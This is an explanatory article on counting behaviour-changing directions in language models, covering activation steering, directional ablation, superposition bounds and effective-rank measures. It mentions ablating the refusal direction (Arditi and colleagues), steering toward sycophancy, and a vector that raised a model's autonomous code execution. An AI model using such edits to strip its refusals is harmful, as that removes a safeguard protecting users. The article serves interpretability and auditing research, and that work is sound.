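# How many independent behaviour-changing directions does a language model have?

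## What is being counted

Activation steering changes a language model's output by editing the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. A researcher adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal state partway through the computation, and the output becomes more formal or more cautious, for example, or turns into a refusal. Such edits now exist for sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dozens of other traits. How many there are in total depends heavily on what one counts, because researchers use the word "direction" so loosely that two of them could give very different numbers for the same model and both be right.

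### The residual stream and two ways to edit it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps one vector, an ordered list of d numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up, and each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. The length d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. The vector's values on a particular input are called activations.

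Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's outputs exactly the same. There is therefore little reason to expect any one of the d coordinates to mean something on its own. Researchers instead look at directions, which are vectors of length one that can point anywhere in the space.

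To steer, one replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The usual recipe for v, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, is a difference of means: run the model on prompts that show the trait and on prompts that don't, average the activations of each set at one layer, and subtract one average from the other.

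Directional ablation removes something instead. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, define it for a unit vector r as

h′ = h − (h·r)r

where the dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. They apply it at every layer and every token position, so that nothing along r survives anywhere in the stream, whereas they add a steering vector at one layer only.

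A toy model with d = 3 shows how the two edits differ. Suppose h = (2, 1, 5) on some input, and the later layers compute a single formality score by adding the first two coordinates. The score is 3, and the third coordinate affects nothing. Steering by adding v = (1, 0, 0) at strength 4 gives (6, 1, 5) and a score of 7. Ablating the same direction gives (0, 1, 5) and a score of 1. Now take an input where h = (−3, 1, 5), with a score of −2. Steering again raises the score by 4. Ablation lowered the first score by 2 but raises this one by 3, because it sets the first coordinate to zero whatever its value.

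Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise a related objection to how researchers combine the two tests. Addition uses a vector's length and direction, while ablation uses only its direction, so success at both is evidence about two different mathematical objects. The tests can also give different results. If the activations along a direction are always zero, ablating it has no effect, but adding to it may still have a large one.

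### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering vectors are appealing mostly because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word embeddings. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

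The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. It is false, because some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form covers only some features. It has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because a counterexample shows only that one particular feature is not covered. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

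In 2023, Nanda and others studied a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to recover the state of the board. Probes for "black piece or white piece" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. The model was the same, so the difference came from the experimenters' guess about what it represented. A count of concept directions depends on the same kind of guess, because it starts from somebody's list of concepts.

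A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model has formed a representation, which probes can detect, from whether the model uses it, which requires an intervention such as steering or ablation to establish.

### Four quantities

The number of dimensions, d, is the easiest quantity to state. The architecture fixes it, and in the toy model it is 3. Activations may make substantial use of far fewer than d dimensions, and measures such as the participation ratio estimate how many.

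Infinitely many directions change the output when pushed. In the toy model, every direction moves the score except those whose first two coordinates cancel, which all lie in one plane. Real models are more complicated, but their directions also vary continuously, so a finite count requires a rule for when two directions are too similar to count separately. For example, if all the directions must be at right angles to each other, there can be at most d of them.

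Features are properties of the input, or of the planned output, that the model represents internally. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes an activation as A times z. The matrix A has d rows and M columns, one column per feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present, with only a few entries above zero. The formula does not set any relationship between M and d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that M can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which researchers call superposition.

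Finding a feature in a model does not guarantee a way to change the model's behaviour. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. They amplified each feature and checked whether the tokens most closely associated with it became more likely. About 60% of the features scored below 0.01 for this effect, on a scale that runs to roughly 1. The test used one neutral prompt and measured only those tokens, so it may have missed other effects. But Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found a similar result by removing features instead of amplifying them. They removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores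 for all possible next tokens changed. Few features shifted those scores in a consistent direction. One reason is that a feature's effect can depend on context. A feature that helps with copying, for example, will favour whichever word the prompt requires.

The last thing to count is the behaviours an observer can tell apart, and this count depends as much on the observer as on the model. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five vectors trained for five traits all mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration moved autonomy more than they moved their own traits. An observer looking at these effects might count one behaviour, but someone reading the tool logs would count at least two, because the autonomy vector raised code execution from none of the model's tool calls to 48% of them, while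 the tool-use vector made 88% of the calls web searches.

### Grades of independence

"Independent" has a similar spread of meanings, and it helps to take them from the loosest to the strictest.

Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Even nearly identical vectors, such as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0), can be linearly independent. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors, and they remain independent under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

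Orthogonal vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. Again, at most d non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Yao and colleagues note that stretching the space unevenly can change the angles between vectors but not whether they are linearly independent. Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence that two concepts are separate, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal.

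To test whether two directions interfere, researchers have to edit one and see whether the other's effect changes. Even orthogonal directions can interfere. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that a vector for one behaviour could still induce a second behaviour, at rates as high as 80%, after the second behaviour's vector had been projected out of it. Interference can also be asymmetric. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two vectors could not predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering.

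Some vectors do pass. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares two families of vectors that shift risky choices. Each kept about 92% of its effect after the researchers removed the other family's span from it. The paper adds a useful warning, which is that a vector can survive the removal of every other family singly and still depend on all of them together. Passing a test in pairs is not the same as passing it as a set. (Work on refusal uses a stricter test still, representational independence, which asks whether ablating one direction changes how strongly another appears at any layer.)

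The strictest demand is that each direction produce a different behaviour. Vectors can meet all the looser conditions and fail this one, as the toy model shows. The score is still the sum of the first two coordinates, and each vector is added at strength 1:

| Vector | Cosine similarity with a | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| b = (0, 1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
| p = (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | +1 |
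| q = (−1, 0, 5) | −0.20 | −1 |

The vectors a and b have exactly the same effect, even though they are orthogonal and ablating one leaves the other's contribution intact. The vectors p and q have opposite effects despite a cosine similarity of 0.92, because nearly all of their length lies along the coordinate that has no effect. The vectors (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 2, 1) are mutually orthogonal, and all three raise the score. A model with three dimensions and one behaviour therefore has a full set of three orthogonal steering vectors for that behaviour, so counting orthogonal vectors would overcount its behaviours.

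In a real model, the Jacobian takes the place of the toy sum. It is a matrix J that gives the first-order change in the output caused by a small change in h. Steering shifts the output by roughly αJv, and adding to v any vector that J sends to zero leaves this estimate unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) build their argument on this fact in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They also extracted vectors for five traits by two methods, in two models, and found near-equal effects from pairs whose cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. However, their statistic compares the vectors' effects with each other, so it would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that different vectors can have similar effects in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language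 Models*. They trained vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, and about equally well, although the cosine similarities between the vectors were as low as 0.07.

### What "behaviour-changing" leaves open

Even with those terms fixed, whether a given direction changes behaviour depends on the layer and strength at which it is applied. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of steering between calm-weather and storm prose, covers 28 layers at eight strengths each, or 224 settings for one vector. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, though the text grew less coherent as strength rose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified model, and confirm on eleven real ones, that the probability of most tokens rises with strength, peaks and then falls. A vector tested at only one strength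 may therefore seem to have no effect, or only to damage the text, even though it would change behaviour at another strength. Strengths also don't carry over between models. The sycophancy experiments in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used values ten times smaller for Qwen than for Gemma because Qwen's activations were smaller at the layer used.

The count also depends on whether v and −v are treated as one direction or two. Their effects need not mirror each other. In the *Typhoon* experiments, it was easy to steer from calm into storm but harder to steer back. Prompts matter at least as much as sign. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of their test questions, and that this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

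The change in behaviour also has to be judged. Braun and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for two answers, which can change without changing the output. Ong and colleagues had another language model grade whole responses for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. A second grader from a different model family largely agreed with the first, so the grades are fairly reliable, but an experiment of this design can't find behaviours outside its list.

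The number of directions would matter to someone checking a model. Elhage and colleagues observed that people keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in large models years after training. Without knowing the total, nobody can tell how much is left to search.

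## How many directions could fit: the mathematical limits

If every direction must be at right angles to all the others, a model can have at most d directions, whatever method is used to find them. That limit is 2,048 for Qwen1.5-1.8B, 4,096 for Qwen1.5-7B and 5,120 for Qwen3-14B, three open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. But two extracted steering vectors are almost never exactly at right angles, and allowing a few degrees of slack raises the maximum by many orders of magnitude.

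### Packing nearly orthogonal directions

Suppose two directions count as separate when their cosine similarity lies between −ε and ε, for some small number ε. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* includes the standard proof that a very large set of such directions exists. Build each direction by flipping a coin d times and writing +1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails, so that the vector has length one. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is an average of d random values, each +1 or −1, so it usually lands near zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of this kind can stray, puts the probability of landing beyond ε on either side at no more than

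2 exp(−dε²/2)

A set of M directions contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair is too close is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs (the union bound), and that sum is less than M² exp(−dε²/2). When M = exp(ε²d/4), this expression equals 1, so the probability that any pair is too close is below 1. At least one sequence of coin flips must therefore produce a set of about exp(ε²d/4) nearly orthogonal directions.

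| Model | Orthogonal limit, d | Guaranteed at ε = 0.1 | Guaranteed at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2,048 | 167 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 362,000 | 2 × 10²² |

Raising the limit on cosine similarity from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the smallest permitted angle between directions only from 84 to 78 degrees, but it multiplies the number of directions guaranteed to fit in Qwen1.5-7B by more than 20 trillion.

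The figures in the table are lower bounds and poor estimates of the true maximum. The first row gives 167, for example, but 2,048 directions fit at exactly right angles. The formula gives more than d directions only when ε exceeds 2√(ln d/d), which is about 0.12 for d = 2,048 and 0.09 for d = 4,096. It is loose because it requires every pair in a single random draw to be close enough to perpendicular. Drawing extra vectors and then discarding one from each pair that is too far from perpendicular raises the guaranteed number to exp(ε²d/2)/4. At ε = 0.1, that gives 7,000 directions instead of 167 for the smallest model, and nearly 200 million instead of 28,000 for Qwen1.5-7B.

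There are also upper limits on how many directions fit. The Welch bound sets a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of M directions in d dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among seven different quantities that researchers call capacity. When the tolerance ε is below 1/√d, the bound rules out exponential growth in d. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, for example, no more than about 6,900 directions fit. For larger tolerances, a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 implies that the logarithm of M can exceed ε²d by at most a factor proportional to log(1/ε). The maximum number of directions therefore grows exponentially with d for a fixed, moderate tolerance, but the rate depends heavily on the tolerance.

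Each of those 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly orthogonal directions is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 orthogonal ones. For small pushes, where the Jacobian predicts the change in output well, the effect of steering along any of them is the sum of the effects of those 4,096 directions, with the same weights. So to first order, steering at one layer can have at most d = 4,096 linearly independent effects. Any further independent effects have to come from the model's non-linear parts.

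### Why sparsity makes crowding tolerable

When features' directions overlap, a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps it. Researchers call this interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied when networks use overlapping directions despite interference. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions than there were features and then rebuild the list. To rebuild it, the network takes a reading along each feature's direction, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). When features were active on most inputs, the trained networks gave the important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. The networks kept more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning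 rarely active.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two features must share one dimension and each is independently on with probability p. The network stores the first feature minus the second, so a positive number means that the first is on and a negative number means that the second is. The output is wrong only when both are on and cancel out. If p is 1%, this happens on one input in 10,000, whereas a network that reserved the dimension for the first feature would miss the second on one input in 100. The total squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without, so sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at 1% the error is fifty times smaller. Sharing works only because ReLU can treat positive and negative numbers differently. The best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

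In the networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Each feature's share of a dimension can be defined as the square of its overlap with itself, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features. The share is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon, and the shares of all the features add up to at most d. For instance, the five features in a pentagon use exactly two dimensions.

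The triangle's three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the ReLU readout recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. But when all three are equally active, they add up to zero, which is also the activation when none are active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart. Activations are sums of many features at once, so the number of directions that fit is not enough to determine how many features a model could store in them.

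### Storing features and reading them out

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* treats storage and readout as separate problems. The activation is again a sparse sum of feature directions, with at most k of the M features active on any input.

If any decoder is allowed, a width d proportional to k log(M/k) is enough to recover every such combination exactly, which is a classical result in compressed sensing. The decoder takes the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. This requires solving a new optimisation problem for each input, which one linear step can't do. A transformer's next layer and a probe both begin with linear steps. The paper therefore also analyses how wide the stream must be if each feature has a fixed probe vector whose dot product with the activation must stay within a set error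 of the feature's true value, on every input with at most k active features.

This requires roughly k² dimensions, whereas free decoding requires roughly k. A width proportional to k² log M is sufficient, and when M is large compared with k, a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(M/k) is necessary. The sufficient width follows from the packing argument. If the feature values are at most 1 and the overlaps are below ε, then k active features cause a total interference of at most kε. To keep the error below one half with five active features, ε has to be 0.1, which guarantees 28,000 directions for Qwen1.5-7B. With ten active features, ε has to be 0.05, and the guarantee falls to about 13, fewer than the 4,096 orthogonal directions that cause no interference at all. The number of directions that fit still grows exponentially with d, but at the widths of real models, k determines whether this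 gives more directions than an orthogonal set.

The second half of the result shows that no arrangement avoids the near-quadratic requirement. For features that are either on or off, the paper proves essentially the same lower bound for probes that include a constant and a ReLU, so adding a threshold does not help. The two-feature example above is consistent with this because its readout was allowed to fail on rare inputs, while the theorem allows no failures.

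Feature directions don't need to be nearly orthogonal. The paper constructs a case in which they all point almost the same way, by taking a nearly orthogonal set and adding one large shared vector to every feature's direction and a different large vector to every probe. Each probe still picks out its own feature, because it only needs to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. Counting nearly orthogonal feature directions would therefore give one, even though the model stores M features. Steering by adding a probe vector to the activations, instead of the feature's own direction, would raise the readings of every feature at once. Neither problem occurs if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

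M also might not be a definite number, because different dictionaries of directions can describe the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a partial answer, assuming that the true features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. It considers efficient dictionaries, meaning those that can't be made smaller without using more features per input, or use fewer features per input without being larger. Any efficient dictionary other than the true one needs at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. M is therefore well defined if we require short descriptions.

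The k² cost comes from demanding correct readings on every possible combination of features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, drop that demand. They take random feature directions and a random set of k active features, and ask how wide the stream must be before a layer of threshold units can read off, for every pair of features, whether both are on. The required width now grows roughly in proportion to k. For a million features, their formulas give between 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions when 10 features are active, and between 21,000 and 29,000 when 100 are, so Qwen1.5-7B would be wide enough for the first case only. (The formulas are exact in the limit of large k and M, and rough at these sizes.)

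Each range comes from differences in how the thresholds are set and what counts as success. Driving the average number of errors to zero takes more width than making all the outputs correct with high probability. This is because the pairs share the same noisy readings, so errors come in rare bursts that can raise the average a great deal. The widths also don't include the threshold units. Each pair has its own, and a million features form nearly 500 billion pairs.

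### Computing with features

A real layer has to compute new features from old ones with a limited number of neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how few neurons could compute the AND of every pair among M on/off features.

Instead of using one neuron per pair, their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its constant to −1, so that it fires when at least two of them are on. The readout for a particular pair averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes set off the same neurons, but if few features are on, this happens rarely and averaging reduces the effect. For a fixed number of active features and a very large total number of features M, the number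 of neurons grows only as a power of log M if each feature arrives on its own input line, and roughly as √M if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that the power in the first case is the eighth, so the number can still be very large. For a million features, log₂⁸ M is about 25 billion.

Each such layer leaves small errors in its outputs, which would grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that clean up the errors. They sketch a proof that a deep network of width d can reproduce a logical circuit about d^1.5 features wide, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that would be 262,144 features for d = 4,096.

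Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first upper limit on how many features a network can compute with. Its core is a counting argument. If a network must be able to put M on/off features into any order, given suitable weights, then each of the M! possible orders needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(M!) bits, or roughly M log₂ M. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 8-bit weights holds 134 million bits, so it can't produce every ordering of more than about 6.3 million features.

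A similar argument covers ordered lists of pairwise ANDs, and it still holds if the network gets a fixed fraction of its test inputs wrong, provided the fraction is below one half. With a constant number of square layers and a constant number of bits per weight, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, far fewer than the exponential number they could store. This limit depends on the number of weights rather than on the geometry of directions. Adler and Shavit built networks that nearly reach the limit and make no errors, using a number of neurons proportional to √M log M. These networks work when at most two input features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons needed by up to the order of v·2^v·log M, where v·2^v is 10,240 for ten active features.

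Shi and colleagues stress that Adler and Shavit's limit applies to one architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, not to a network specialised for a single task. The all-pairs design can therefore exceed n²/log n without contradicting the limit. About √M neurons produce around M²/2 ANDs, which is closer to n⁴ than to n², but the required outputs in Hänni's task never change, so the weights don't have to record which of many tasks to perform. The n²/log n figure is not a strict ceiling on the features that a particular trained model computes, although it is a sensible guide if what the model has learned is as arbitrary as a random list.

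The gap between d^1.5 and nearly n² has a different source. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to the threshold that Adler and Shavit's networks apply after every stage, which removes the accumulated error. Shi and colleagues doubt that removing this error fully explains the gap, since the two results also differ in their tasks and in which inputs they cover.

### What training finds

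All of these networks are hand-built, and gradient descent may not find anything like them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the all-pairs AND task, and the result did not approach the theoretical limits, even though the experiment restricted only the neurons and allowed plenty of weights. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and the number it learned depended on how training penalised errors. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the other half. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that each feature in this second network used five to seven neurons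 and that each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features.

Hänni and colleagues also show how a probe can succeed on a feature that the model never uses. They proved that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights lets a linear probe read the AND of any two features. They suggest that this is why researchers have successfully probed language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts, even ones that have no evident use in the models. If a model corrects small errors, as their error-correcting layers do, it would also remove small steering pushes, so many directions would have no effect until the push was strong enough. They cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which small changes to the activations barely changed the output, though they regard this as weak evidence of error correction.

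None of these theorems gives a figure for a trained model unless we know how many features are active at once, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether most features are sparse at all. Shi and colleagues searched the literature and found no study of a trained network that reported how many features per dimension could be recovered for a stated list of features, decoder and error tolerance. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't provide this number either, because the researcher chooses it. Far more than 4,096 nearly orthogonal directions could fit in Qwen1.5-7B, but that limit doesn't depend on how many the trained model uses.

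## The effective rank of activations

A trained model's activations may not spread evenly over all d dimensions of the residual stream. If they occupied only 50, one might guess that the model has about 50 independent things to vary, and perhaps about 50 behaviours to steer. Published measurements of this spread for small models of width 768 range from about 10 to more than 600, though most of that gap could come from researchers using different formulas.

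### Several measures of one spectrum

All the standard measures of effective rank start from the spectrum of the activations. To compute it, a researcher runs the model on many tokens, records the activations at one layer, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are d of them. The variances along these components, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, form the spectrum.

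The simplest summary is the number of components needed to reach a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest single variance. The participation ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli proposed a measure based on entropy, which they called the effective rank. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the activation matrix divided by the sum of all the singular values. These singular values are proportional to the standard deviations √λ. When k variances are equal and the rest are zero, the last three measures equal k.

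Authors don't use the names consistently. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name effective rank, but applies the entropy formula to shares of variance instead of singular values. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) uses the same name for the number of components that hold 90% of the variance. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the participation ratio to individual neurons instead of principal components, so two neurons that always move together count as two dimensions instead of one.

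An invented spectrum shows how much these choices matter. Suppose there are ten variances, one of 81 and nine of 1. The largest makes up 90% of the total variance. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, which are one 9 and nine 1s, so the largest singular value makes up half of their sum.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Value without the 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 99% of variance | count from the largest | 10 | 9 |
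| Effective rank (singular values) | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = √λᵢ / Σ√λ | 6.0 | 9 |
| Effective rank (variances) | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ | 1.7 | 9 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 1.23 | 9 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / λ₁ | 1.11 | 9 |
| Components for 90% of variance | count from the largest | 1 | 9 |

A dominant component caps the participation ratio. Let p be its share of the variance, so that λ₁ = pΣλ. The sum of squared variances is at least λ₁² = p²(Σλ)², so the participation ratio can't exceed 1/p². Here p is 0.9, so the cap is 1.235. Adding a million small components would not raise the ratio above this cap if the dominant component kept its 90% share. The stable rank is exactly 1/p, so it depends only on the largest component's share of the variance.

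### Values for language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, computed Roy and Vetterli's effective rank for several models. They recorded 10 million activation vectors for each type of activation. The table gives their results for the middle layer, both for the residual stream and for what the attention part of that layer adds to it. (Attention is the part that moves information between tokens.)

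| Model | d | Text | Residual stream | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | mixed English | 656 (85%) | 515 (67%) |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | mixed English | 662 (86%) | 434 (57%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | mixed English | 2,327 (91%) | 1,670 (65%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | mixed English | 3,611 (88%) | 2,506 (61%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | mixed English | 990 (39%) | 1,122 (44%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | Chinese | 3,140 (77%) | 2,356 (58%) |
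| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | computer code | 2,000 (49%) | 2,410 (59%) |

Wang and colleagues summarise the residual stream as close to full rank, at around 90% of d, and attention outputs as much lower, at around 60%. The Llama and Pythia models fit that summary, but the Qwen models don't fit well. The researchers trace much of the low rank of attention outputs to the matrix that combines the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Each head writes to its own subspace, and together the heads have enough dimensions to fill the stream, but their subspaces overlap.

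The participation ratio is far lower. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models with the same width and depth as GPT-2 and found a ratio of roughly 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last layer. Such low ratios can occur alongside an effective rank of 656. For example, if one of 768 components has 32% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 10 and the effective rank is about 730.

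How dimensionality varies across layers also depends on the measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of the residual stream falls only from 3,664 at layer 7 to 3,634 at layer 23. Oskin's participation ratio is lowest in the middle of the network, while intrinsic dimension is highest in the middle in all six models that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) tested.

In the table, the effective rank grows with width from GPT-2 to Llama. However, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports no such growth in the participation ratio across eighteen models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. It measured only subspaces related to the model's next prediction, so the ratio could still grow elsewhere in the residual stream.

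Li and colleagues tracked the entropy measure through training in saved copies of the OLMo and Pythia models. It fell, rose by a factor of two to three, then fell again. The models' outputs matched the statistics of short phrases in the training data most closely near the end of the rise, while accuracy on factual questions improved mostly during the second fall. A falling effective rank therefore doesn't mean a model is losing abilities. Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, and the second fall disappeared if all classes were equally common or if the model had as many dimensions as classes. Language models meet neither condition, because some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is larger than d.

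Effective rank continued to change after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose as developers trained the model to imitate example answers and then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. It fell when they used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in its answers.

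### Intrinsic dimension

The measures so far treat activations as filling a flat space. If activations lie on a curved surface instead, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, called its intrinsic dimension, may be much smaller than the number of dimensions the surface spans. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier spans two dimensions, but a single angle gives the position on it. A curve could span all 4,096 dimensions of a residual stream and still have an intrinsic dimension of one.

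The usual estimators compare distances between neighbouring points. TwoNN, for instance, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest neighbour to get a ratio μ. In a space of k dimensions, the probability that μ exceeds x is x⁻ᵏ, so high-dimensional data have ratios close to 1. With n points, the estimate of k is n / Σ ln μᵢ. If ln μ averages 0.1, the estimate is 10.

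*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that the choice of sample can change an estimate of intrinsic dimension. In Qwen3-8B, the estimate was higher for nouns than for prepositions when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. The order reversed when the sample contained 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences of each word.

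This happens because activations for the same word cluster together. If the estimator uses k neighbours and the sample holds more than k occurrences of each word, it measures how one word varies between contexts. With fewer occurrences, it starts to measure how words differ. For N samples, this shift begins when the sample contains N/k different words, or about 78 for 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours. Osman and colleagues confirmed this prediction in several models. They also cite 2026 work by Schulte and Rügamer, who found that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's activations.

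### Outliers, averages and samples

In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first one in the text. Researchers call these massive activations. A coordinate that is 8,000 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest has a variance of about 64,000. That is more than 40 times the combined variance of 1,500 coordinates that each have a variance of 1.

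*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models like this, one or two components held 50% to 90% of the variance in the layers with massive activations. Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose largest activations were 30 to 40, needed hundreds of components to account for that much variance. By the cap above, a component with half of the variance limits the participation ratio to 4, however the rest is distributed.

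Researchers can remove the outliers before measuring, as Wang and colleagues did with activations whose length was more than five standard deviations above the mean, but it isn't obvious that they should. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer, which was meant to make the outliers unnecessary. The outliers formed again inside that channel during training, which the paper presents as evidence that they have a function.

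Failing to subtract the average has much the same effect as an outlier. Suppose nine coordinates have a variance of 1, and a tenth equals 9 on every token. With centring, the tenth contributes no variance, so the participation ratio is 9. Without centring, its squared value of 81 is counted as variance, which gives the same spectrum as the invented one above and a ratio of 1.23.

The number of samples also limits the effective rank, because n centred activations can't span more than n − 1 dimensions. An effective rank computed from 200 prompts, with one activation from each, is below 200 in any model. Estimates from large samples are very stable. When Wang and colleagues repeated one measurement on five different sets of 10 million tokens, the effective rank was 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

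That stability holds only within one kind of text. In the same layer, Qwen3-8B's residual stream had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on code. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) averages over six sources, including web pages, scientific papers and code, to reduce this effect. But the average still depends on which sources are chosen, and an auditor may care most about inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain.

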